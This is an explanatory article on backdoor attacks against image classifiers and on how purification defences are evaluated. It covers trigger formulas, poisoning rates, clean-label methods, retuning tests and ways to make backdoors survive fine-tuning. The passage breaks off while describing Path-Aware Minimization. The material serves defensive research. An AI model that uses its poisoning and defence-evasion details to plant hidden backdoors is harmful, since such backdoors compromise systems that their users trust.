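# Designing stronger backdoor attacks to test whether defended models are truly robust

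## What a backdoor is and how defences are scored

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The trigger may be a sticker, a faint pattern or a slight distortion, and it usually makes the classifier choose one particular wrong class. Researchers have proposed many ways to remove backdoors from models, and they judge these defences mainly by how often the trigger still works afterwards.

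### From poisoned data to a wrong answer

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one of the first backdoors in a neural network that reads handwritten digits, using MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Trained without the backdoor, the network misread 0.50% of the test images. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. To make the network read a 1 with this trigger as a 5, an attacker copies training images of a 1, brightens the corner pixel, labels the copies "5" and adds them to the training set.

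The backdoor forms during training. A neural network computes its answer from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on the examples. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search for the weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all pairs (x, y) in D, where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and D is the training set, including the poisoned examples. This objective treats poisoned and honest pairs alike. The network can fit both by learning the digits as usual and adding an exception for the lit pixel. In networks trained to read every triggered digit as the next one up, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters, or small pattern detectors, that seemed to recognise only the trigger.

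The attack that turned a 1 into a 5 failed on 0.09% of triggered images, the highest failure rate among the 90 digit pairs tested. The error rate on images without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who tests such a network only on ordinary digits has no reason to reject it.

The same method worked on a detector of US traffic signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

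### Notation and measurements

Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct class, t(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y* the attacker's target class. A backdoored model satisfies two conditions at once:

f(x) = y  and  f(t(x)) = y*

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) uses this form with slightly different letters. The target can also depend on the true class, as in the attack that shifts every digit's label up by one, but most experiments use a single target for all inputs.

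An invented example shows how researchers measure the two conditions. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes and the attacker alters 2,500 of them. The poisoning rate, the altered share of the training examples, is 5%. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, and the trained model labels 9,300 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The evaluator then excludes the 1,000 test images that belong to the target class, because the model should assign them to that class anyway, and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. The model assigns 8,910 of these to the target class, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,910 out of 9,000, or 99%.

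Suppose a defender now applies a defence to the model, and the ASR falls to 3%, or 270 images. The model can still misclassify some of the other 8,730. It might label 7,650 correctly and assign the remaining 1,080 to other wrong classes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, which would be 85% in this example.

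An ASR of 3% also may not indicate a backdoor, because any classifier makes mistakes and some of them land in the target class by chance. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained control models with ten or fewer poisoned images, too few to install a working backdoor, and the models they accepted as clean still had an ASR between 0.6% and 4.5%. For this reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports ASR and clean accuracy for the backdoored model and a matching clean one, using the same triggered images for both.

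Evaluations must report clean accuracy alongside ASR because a defender can always remove a backdoor by ruining the model. Xu and colleagues make this point about any test that measures only residual ASR. Many papers nevertheless omit clean accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, while about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

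A defence can score well on both ASR and clean accuracy and still damage the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But one class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of three repetitions, and gains on other classes offset this loss in the overall figure.

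### Who plants the backdoor

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The customer specifies the network's structure, receives the weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The supplier can alter the data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who can slip a few examples into the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% against a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images.

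Researchers distinguish between the two attackers, usually calling their attacks data poisoning and supply-chain (or training-controlled) attacks. Wu and colleagues classify BadNets as data poisoning, even though its scenario involves a dishonest supplier, because the attack only requires altered data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers a newer route for data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes a benchmark or a training set that improves scores on it. Developers who train on the data to get a good score also introduce the backdoor into their models.

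How well a backdoor can hide depends a good deal on who planted it. An attacker who only poisons the training data influences the weights indirectly, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that such attacks can leave separable signatures in the model's internal representations. A model supplier can add a training penalty on those signatures or edit the weights directly. A defence's success against data poisoning is therefore weak evidence that it will protect against a malicious supplier.

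### Dirty labels, clean labels and the standard attacks

An image of a 1 labelled "5" is a dirty-label poison. Anyone who looks at it can see the mistake, and according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such poisons are often the easiest for automatic filters to catch too. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Tsipras, Turner and Mądry looked for a way to keep every label plausible. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

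Clean-label attacks are much harder to do well. A photograph of a bird already contains what a network needs to classify it as a bird, so the trigger adds little useful information during training. Tsipras and colleagues addressed this by altering the images so that their natural content was hard to classify and the trigger was the easier cue. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks by poisoning 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs that is the field's usual test bed. A BadNets patch reached an ASR of 88.12% with dirty labels and 2.60% with clean ones, compared with 0.44% for a model trained on untouched data.

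Five attacks come up again and again in work on defences:

- BadNets covers part of the image with a fixed patch. If the mask m marks the patch's position and p is its pattern, then t(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.
- Blended, the attack by Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture k faintly into the whole image: t(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x. Their best-known k is a Hello Kitty cartoon. A small α makes it hard to see.
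- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in *WaNet* (2021), bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field and adds no foreign content. In a test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images passed as genuine, against 8.7% of images with a patch. The attacker controls training and also teaches the model to ignore other, random warps. On CIFAR-10 the result was 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% ASR.
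- Input-Aware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trains a second network that generates a different trigger for each image. This too requires control of training. A trigger made for one image should fail on another, and on CIFAR-10 the model still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different image. With the right trigger the ASR was 99.32%.
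- Narcissus is a clean-label attack for someone who has examples of the target class only. Its trigger is the product of an optimisation that makes it resemble the most typical features of that class. With the same 25 poisoned images it reached 97.36% ASR, using an amplified trigger at test time.

BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, remain the two most common test cases in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

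### What defenders do, and what they have to work with

A defender can act at several points. Before training, they can search a dataset of doubtful origin for poisoned examples. During training, they can set up the procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor even though the data contains poison. After training, they can inspect or change the finished model, or screen each input as it arrives once the model is in use. Nearly 60% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues act after training and 33% during it. A customer who has bought a finished model from a dishonest supplier can use only the defences that act after training.

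Defences also differ in whether they detect a backdoor or try to remove it. Neural Cleanse, one of the oldest detectors, looks for the smallest pattern for each class that makes the model classify clean images as that class. If one class needs an abnormally small pattern, the model probably has a backdoor that targets that class. The Input-Aware attack evades this test because no single small pattern works on all images.

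Purification is any change to a trained model that aims to remove a backdoor, and the resulting model is called a defended model. Some methods prune the model, such as Fine-Pruning, which deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean images and then trains the network a little further. Others fine-tune it, which means training it further on clean data, often with an extra objective. I-BAU, for example, repeatedly searches for small perturbations that make the model misclassify and trains it to resist them.

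Purifying a model requires access to its weights and, nearly always, a small set of clean examples. Wu and colleagues give their fine-tuning defences 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Eight of the nine purification methods that Xu, Liu and colleagues compared need clean data. Abad and colleagues call a clean dataset a standard assumption, but they doubt that people who download a model from a public repository can usually get clean data from its original training set.

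The defender does not normally have the trigger, the target class or any poisoned examples, and so cannot calculate the ASR. Only the researcher who planted the backdoor can, so every published ASR comes from a test in which the evaluator already knew the trigger and target class. A defender with a suspect model has to hope that the result also holds for that model.

Even in the rehearsal, the measurement covers only one trigger and the weights as they are on the day of the test. A fall in ASR from 99% to 3% could mean that purification erased the backdoor from the weights. It could also mean that most of the backdoor is still there and purification only cut its link to the output, or that the model no longer responds to that exact trigger but would still respond to a slightly different one. Song and colleagues observe that recent work still judges purification by ASR and overall clean accuracy,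 and caution that a low ASR does not necessarily mean the backdoor has been robustly removed.

Sha and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning, either ordinary or with a modified schedule, lowered the ASR of the attacks they tested, and they called for more advanced attacks to assess how vulnerable models are. How much their finding supports that call depends on what a low ASR after purification shows, which is unclear from the scores alone.

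## The finding that fine-tuning removes backdoors

Fine-tuning had a poor reputation as a defence before 2022. The Fine-Pruning paper argued in 2018 that fine-tuning alone could not remove a backdoor, and later methods added either a search for the trigger or a second network to guide the training. Sha and colleagues argued that defenders could do without most of these additions if they chose the learning rate well, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

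### Three ways of using a downloaded model

Their experiments covered six attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware, LF and BadEncoder. LF hides its trigger from tests that examine an image's frequencies. BadEncoder attacks encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for a smaller classifier to use.

A user who downloads an encoder adds a classifier and trains it for their own task. BadEncoder makes the encoder give every triggered image nearly the same numbers as one image of the attacker's choice, so the new classifier puts them all in that image's class. The attack assumes that the user trains only the classifier. Under that assumption, an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, had an ASR of 99.8%. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder as well, the ASR fell to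 12.7% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Many users already fine-tune the encoder because it improves accuracy, so the defence requires no extra work from them. But this evidence comes from a single attack that is not very reliable. With an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, BadEncoder had an ASR of 0.2% even when the encoder was not fine-tuned.

In the transfer scenario, the user takes a trained classifier, replaces its last layer and trains the whole network on a new task. The attacker's target class no longer exists, so the attacker can only hope that the new model still assigns triggered images to a single class. Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-100 models and fine-tuned them for CIFAR-10 or for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks.

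The hardest case was the standalone scenario, in which someone downloads a classifier that already does the right job and would fine-tune it only as a precaution. Although Sha and colleagues gave the defender a clean copy of the model's own training data, ordinary fine-tuning still did badly. A CIFAR-10 model with the Blended backdoor had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs.

### Super-fine-tuning

The proposed remedy, super-fine-tuning, changes only the learning rate. The rate rises linearly from a low base to a high peak, falls back, and repeats this cycle for about ten epochs. It then keeps cycling, but with a much lower peak. In the main experiments, the base was 0.0003 and the peaks were 0.1 and then 0.001.

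The schedule oscillates because Sha and colleagues saw a trade-off when they varied the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning. At 0.0001 the ASR was still high after 100 epochs, at 0.001 it fell gradually, and at 0.1 the backdoor stopped working within one epoch. Clean accuracy was best at the small rates. The schedule therefore alternates between high rates, meant to remove the backdoor, and low rates, meant to preserve accuracy.

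On the standalone Blended model, super-fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.8% to 8.1% and left clean accuracy at about 94%. It took about five minutes on one GPU (0.089 GPU hours). Of the six other defences compared, only Neural Cleanse also stopped Blended on CIFAR-10, but it failed to detect Input-Aware, LF and WaNet. The Blended result is better evidence of how well the method works than the BadNets result, because the paper gives two different final ASRs for BadNets, 0.9% and 7.3%.

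These results depended on having plenty of clean data. With a fifth of the training set, the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.4%, but with a tenth (5,000 images) it stayed at 95.4%. Fine-tuning defences in BackdoorBench get only 2,500 images. Sha and colleagues fixed this failure by raising the high peak of the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, again with a tenth of the data, this reduced the ASR of Blended from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

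A real defender could easily miss this repair. Someone with 5,000 clean images who tried both peaks could compare the two models only by accuracy, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. They would have good reason to keep the model with 91.9% accuracy, which is the one with a working backdoor.

Later experiments found the same trade-off. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.005 preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but did not remove conventional backdoors, while a rate of 0.01 removed them but reduced accuracy. *When the World Lies* (2026) includes a clean-model control but studies a different kind of system, a world model, which predicts the results of actions so that a controller can learn from the predictions. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.0001, the trigger still cut the controller's score from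 952 to 17. At 0.003, the trigger had no such effect, but a never-poisoned model fine-tuned at that rate scored 156, compared with 957 at the lower rate.

### Planting the same backdoor again

Sha and colleagues also tested whether a defended model is easier to backdoor a second time. They assumed an attacker who can retrain the defended model and repeats the original attack with the same trigger and training procedure. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%, a clean model needed 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 81.9%, while defended models passed that level in three to six.

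They treated this as a side effect of the defences, called it a "backdoor sequela", and recommended that evaluators measure it. They also tested for side effects on privacy and found that super-fine-tuning did no harm, since it became slightly harder to work out which images had been in the training set.

However, the head start suggests that part of the backdoor was still in the weights after the defence. If the defence had returned the model to the state of one that never saw the trigger, relearning the backdoor should have taken about as long as learning it, but it took three to six epochs instead of 15. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) later used brief retraining to test whether defences had removed the backdoor, and leading defences failed. How much remains seems to vary between methods. At a poisoning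 rate of 0.1%, three epochs raised the ASR of a super-fine-tuned model to only 2.3%, compared with 76.3% for a model from ABL, a method that trains on the poisoned data and then unlearns the examples it has identified as suspicious.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Sha and colleagues showed that a high learning rate helps but said little about why. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a CIFAR-10 model with the Blended backdoor. Fine-tuning it for 100 epochs on 5% of the training data lowered its ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already classified the clean images well, so fine-tuning had little to correct. The gradients, which determine the direction and size of each weight update, were small throughout the layer they examined and no larger for neurons involved in the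 backdoor than for others.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined how far the weights need to move. They drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and tested the model at points along it:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the model improved on clean images, but three of the four backdoors, all except BadNets, kept working. Fine-tuning had stopped at t = 1. Slightly beyond that point, the ASR of the other three also fell sharply, while performance on clean images barely changed.

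To explain this, Wei and colleagues assume that the original training left the model at a minimum of the backdoor loss B, which is low when triggered images go to the target class. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the change in B nearby depends on its curvature. With H as the matrix of second derivatives of B at θ₀,

B(θ(t)) − B(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2) (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ₁ − θ₀)

When fine-tuning moves the model twice as far, the backdoor loss rises four times as much. A high learning rate is a crude way to move the model farther. Wei and colleagues instead reward distance directly, while requiring the loss on clean images to stay low.

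The formula also implies that an attacker should make B nearly flat in the direction that fine-tuning takes, so that the right-hand side stays close to zero and the backdoor survives. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* describes an attack based on this principle. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, most of its backdoors kept an ASR of at least 60% under fine-tuning defences that removed conventional backdoors.

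Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the poisoning rate. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed BadNets and Blended when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data or more, but failed at 5% or less. With 1% poisoned, BadNets still had an ASR of 99.8% after fine-tuning. They traced the difference to the model's features, the internal numbers that the last layer uses to classify an image. In a Blended model with 10% poisoning, the features of triggered images formed a separate cluster. With 1%, they were mixed with those of genuine images of the target class, and fine-tuning did not separate them.

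On this account, Sha and colleagues tested their attacks under conditions that were relatively easy for a defender. But both they and Zhu and colleagues found that Blended survived ordinary fine-tuning at 10% poisoning, so the pattern is not uniform. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BadNets models in two set-ups. The average ASR afterwards was 1.5% with BackdoorBench's procedure and 10% poisoning, and 37% in their own set-up with 5% poisoning. The set-ups also used slightly different networks, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole gap.

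### Three stronger defences

Zhu and colleagues designed FT-SAM to produce larger gradients where the backdoor is likely to be. They had noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights. Their method adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing way of training a model so that its loss stays low even if something disturbs the weights slightly. It solves

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

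Here L is the loss on clean images, w the weights, ε the disturbance and ρ a limit on its size. T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, so it allows large weights a larger disturbance than small ones. Each training step finds the disturbance that most increases the loss, computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the undisturbed weights. The disturbed model no longer fits the clean images well, so training again has errors to correct, and the corrections are largest for neurons tied to the backdoor.

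Using 5% of the clean data, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The ASR of Blended fell to 4.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 92.1%, slightly higher than before the defence. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) gives a related reason to expect such methods to work. It conjectures that a backdoored model, because it has to fit two sorts of data at once, may settle in a sharper minimum than a clean model, one where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly. Moving the model to a smoother minimum for clean data would then remove the backdoor. Measurements on six attacks support the conjecture.

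Min and colleagues designed feature shift tuning (FST) to address the mixed-up features. They began with two simpler experiments at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, where ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 74.4%. In the first, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network. The ASR fell to 15.1%, but clean accuracy was almost three points below that of the undefended models. In the second, they trained the new last layer with the rest of the network. Clean accuracy dropped less, but the features changed too little and the ASR was 52.6%.

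FST also starts from a random last layer and trains the whole network, but adds a penalty for returning to the old arrangement:

min over θ, w of E[ℓ(f(w; φ(θ; x)), y)] + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here φ denotes the features, θ the weights that produce them, w the new last layer, and w₀ the backdoored one. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two layers point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes w away from w₀, and the network must rearrange its features to keep classifying correctly. Without the constraint on the length of w, training could reduce the penalty indefinitely by making w longer. The old last layer stands in for the backdoor's features, which a defender without the trigger cannot observe.

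FST reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.52%, with clean accuracy of 93.1%, using 2% of the training data and ten epochs. Min and colleagues' tests included Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean images mixed together in the features, and FST reduced its ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%. In the same comparison, a simplified version of FT-SAM left an average ASR of 22.1%, far higher than the 2.5% that Zhu and colleagues reported for the full method at a 10% poisoning rate.

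I-BAU is older than super-fine-tuning, although Sha and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tried to make up for the missing trigger by searching for patterns that could act as one:

min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The pattern δ is the same for all n clean images, as a trigger would be, and C limits its size. The inner search looks for the pattern that does the most damage, and the outer step trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The defender does not need to know the target class, because δ only has to make the model answer incorrectly. If the search is thorough and ends with a loss near zero, no pattern within the limit, including the attacker's, can mislead the model when added to those images.

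The difficulty lies in the search. When Zeng and colleagues simply alternated the two steps, the ASR varied erratically over 20 runs. One reason is that every change to the model also changes which pattern is worst. Writing H for the average loss above, I-BAU updates the model with the gradient

∇_θ H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ H

in which the second term accounts for the way the worst pattern δ(θ) shifts as the weights change. With only 100 clean images from CIFAR-10, the method cut the ASR of a watermark trigger from almost 100% to 4%, at a cost of eight points of clean accuracy. It did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 60.5% there after I-BAU, compared with 1.2% after FT-SAM, and suspected that the larger images made the search harder.

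### From a successful defence to a call for stronger attacks

Sha and colleagues did not set out the reasoning behind their call for more advanced attacks, but it needs at least two premises.

The attacks that Sha and colleagues tested were largely not built to survive fine-tuning. WaNet, Input-Aware and LF are designed to hide a trigger from people, pattern detectors or frequency analysis, which does not in itself make a backdoor durable. BadEncoder is designed for a user who trains a new classifier but leaves the encoder unchanged. Sha and colleagues knew of an attack made for transfer learning but left it out because it had performed poorly.

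The finding that fine-tuning removes backdoors does not hold across the whole field, however. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) had already presented a more durable attack on language models. Earlier work had found that higher learning rates removed backdoors, but this backdoor kept working until the rate was so high that fine-tuning itself failed. Image researchers in 2022 therefore had some reason to expect that durable backdoors were possible.

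The other premise is that the evidence for a defence is only as strong as the strongest attack it has been tested against. An attacker can read about a defence before choosing how to get past it, so an average over attacks that someone else designed for other purposes is not very informative. The attacker cares about the highest ASR that any attack available to them can achieve after the defence. An experiment tests only a few of those attacks, so the highest ASR it measures is a lower bound on that maximum. Six results under 10% would show that those six attacks fail under the tested conditions, but would not put an upper limit on what another attack could achieve.

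The two premises together justify looking for stronger attacks, but they do not imply that any exist. If a long and competent search found none, that would be good evidence for the defence. The conclusion also depends on what "the tested conditions" include. Sha and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-type networks, and architecture can matter a great deal. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the attacker edits a network's last layers and the defender fine-tunes those layers on clean CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet-18, but the ASR stayed above 99% in a simple convolutional network and a vision transformer.

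### The case that the threat was overstated

The same experiments could instead show that backdoors are less dangerous than published attack success rates (ASRs) imply. ASRs close to 100% come from models that nobody has changed since the attack, but people who download encoders and pre-trained classifiers normally train them further. This conclusion holds if fine-tuning with little compute defeats every attack that anyone could carry out in practice. An elaborate new attack that works in a laboratory would not change it unless a real attacker could use that attack.

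Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, provide the best support for this view. They consider an attacker who poisons a share α of the data once and then has no influence on later training. For losses that are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, they prove that fine-tuning on clean data brings the weights within a distance ε of the clean optimum after

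αγ / (ε(ασ₁ + (1 − α)σ₂))

steps. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ are lower limits on the curvature of the poisoned and clean losses, and γ is an upper limit for the poisoned one. Removal is then only a matter of time, and a learning rate that starts large and shrinks is the fastest way to get there. Li and colleagues also ran experiments with real networks, which they updated repeatedly on clean images that changed a little each time. BadNets, Blended and WaNet all began with an ASR of at least 99% and faded over the updates, while clean accuracy stayed level.

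The proof does not carry over to neural networks, whose loss has many minima. Wei and colleagues found that models at some of these minima classify clean images well and still contain the backdoor. The formula also gives more steps for a larger α, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Min and colleagues that backdoors are harder to remove from lightly poisoned models. The experiments are more persuasive, but they cover three attacks from 2017 to 2021 and models under continual maintenance. Fine-tuning does not protect someone who downloads a finished classifier and uses it without changing it.

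More recent attacks are evidence against the claim that fine-tuning removes every backdoor. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) compares several attacks under FST. Its own attack kept an ASR between 31% and 100%, depending on the dataset and poisoning rate, while all the others fell to single digits. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) introduces an encoder backdoor meant to work after the user has fine-tuned the model on clean data, which BadEncoder did not attempt.

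Whether such attacks are practical depends on the attacker. Someone who can only slip examples into a dataset has to guess how the developer will train the model and how others will modify it later. For this attacker, it remains plausible that fine-tuning removes the backdoor in many settings. A dishonest supplier is in a much better position, because they can test their own model against the published defences and release it only if the backdoor survives. Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced Grond, an attack for this kind of supplier, in 2025.

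## Removed or suppressed: retraining the defended model

To design attacks that survive purification, an evaluator first needs to know what purification does to the attacks it seems to defeat. A small invented network illustrates why the attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to determine this. One neuron detects the trigger, with an activation a of 10 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A weight w of 2 connects this neuron to the target class's score, so the trigger adds 20 to that score, which is enough to make the network predict the target class.

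One defence sets w to 0. Another also destroys the detector, so that a is 0 for every image. The two defended networks give identical answers to all images, so they have the same ASR and accuracy, but they respond differently to further training. On a triggered image labelled with the target class, the gradient for w is g·a, where g is the gradient for the class score. In the first network a is still 10, so training starts to rebuild the connection at the first step. In the second network a is 0, so the gradient for w is also 0 and training has to build a new detector first.

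The first defence suppressed the backdoor and the second removed it. To define the difference, let θ_p be the weights of the defended model, θ_c the weights of a comparable model trained without poisoned data, and R a fixed retraining procedure. ASR(θ) is the attack's success rate on a model with weights θ, using the original trigger.

- Suppressed: ASR(θ_p) ≈ ASR(θ_c), but ASR(R(θ_p)) is much higher than ASR(R(θ_c)) for some R.
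- Removed: ASR(R(θ_p)) ≈ ASR(R(θ_c)) for every R, including the recipe that changes nothing.

The usual evaluation tests the defended model without retraining it, so a suppressed backdoor passes just as a removed one does. Retraining with a single recipe can prove that the backdoor was only suppressed, but no number of recipes can prove that it was removed, because an untried recipe might still reveal suppression.

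Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that designed FT-SAM, define removal by outputs instead. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, they call unlearning complete when the defended model gives the same answers as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. Both invented networks could meet that definition, although one still has a working trigger detector. In their experiments, Zhu, Wei and colleagues apply a stricter test than their definition requires by also retraining the defended models.

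### The retuning test

The test they use comes from the 2024 paper by Min and colleagues, who retrained defended CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images. Only a few of these images had the trigger and the target label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, two for the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and ten for SSBA, which adds a different invisible pattern to each image. The rest were clean and kept the model accurate. Sha and colleagues had also put backdoors back into defended models, but they did so by repeating the full original attack.

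The test uses so few poisoned images because it is informative only if a clean model fails to learn the backdoor from them. Min and colleagues note that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's ASR.

They compared the defended models with a clean model and with one produced by what they call exact purification. This meant fine-tuning the backdoored model for 20 epochs on clean data in which a tenth of the images carried the real trigger but kept their correct labels. A real defender could not do this without knowing the trigger, but the comparison shows whether a model that once had the backdoor can pass the test at all.

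The table gives the ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 models at a 5% poisoning rate. Before retuning, they all had an ASR below 6%. ANP prunes the neurons that seem most sensitive to small disturbances, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
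| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Min and colleagues report that, averaged over all their settings, ANP models regained about 82% ASR and FST models about 85%. FST was their own earlier defence and had looked like one of the best by ASR alone. Exact purification stayed at or below 6.3% on all three datasets.

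A few defended models resisted retuning. In the larger ResNet-50, I-BAU models regained an ASR of only 17.9% on BadNets. With 1% poisoning, an ANP model with the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8%, below the clean model's 2.8%. The results show that existing defences usually, but not always, left the backdoor behind, and that the ASR before retuning did not reveal it.

### The line back to the backdoored weights

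Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity to explain why exact purification held. Two networks are linearly connected if error does not rise noticeably along the straight line between their weights. Wei and colleagues followed a straight line from the backdoored weights W₀ (at t = 0) through the fine-tuned weights (at t = 1) and beyond. Min and colleagues followed the line in the opposite direction, from the purified model at t = 1 towards W₀.

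The error on clean images barely changed along the line, so clean accuracy does not measure how far purification has moved the model. The models at the two ends behave in opposite ways on triggered images, so the backdoor has to return somewhere between them. For most defences, the ASR had already risen above 20% in the half of the line nearer to W₀. The exactly purified models had an ASR of 2% or less at the same points. Their backdoor returned only at t below 0.2, where more than 80% of the weight mixture came from the backdoored model.

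Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary purification stops too early, at weights where the backdoor no longer works but that are still close to weights where it does, so a little retraining can restore it. As a simplification, suppose the backdoor works up to a distance r from W₀. If the purified model is at distance d, the backdoor returns at t = r/d. For the same r, a return at t = 0.2 rather than 0.5 would then mean that purification had moved the model 2.5 times as far from W₀.

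On its own, this is a correlation. Exact purification differs from the other methods in more than distance, and retraining does not have to follow the straight line. If this explanation is right, though, a defence that pushes the model farther from W₀ along this line should do better in the retuning test.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to do exactly that. It trains the weights W to solve

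min over W of E[ℓ(f(W + ρ·d/‖d‖; x), y)], with d = W₀ − W

The vector d points from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, and ρ sets the length of a step in that direction. The training examples are clean images and images with BTI-DBF's reconstruction of the trigger, all correctly labeled.

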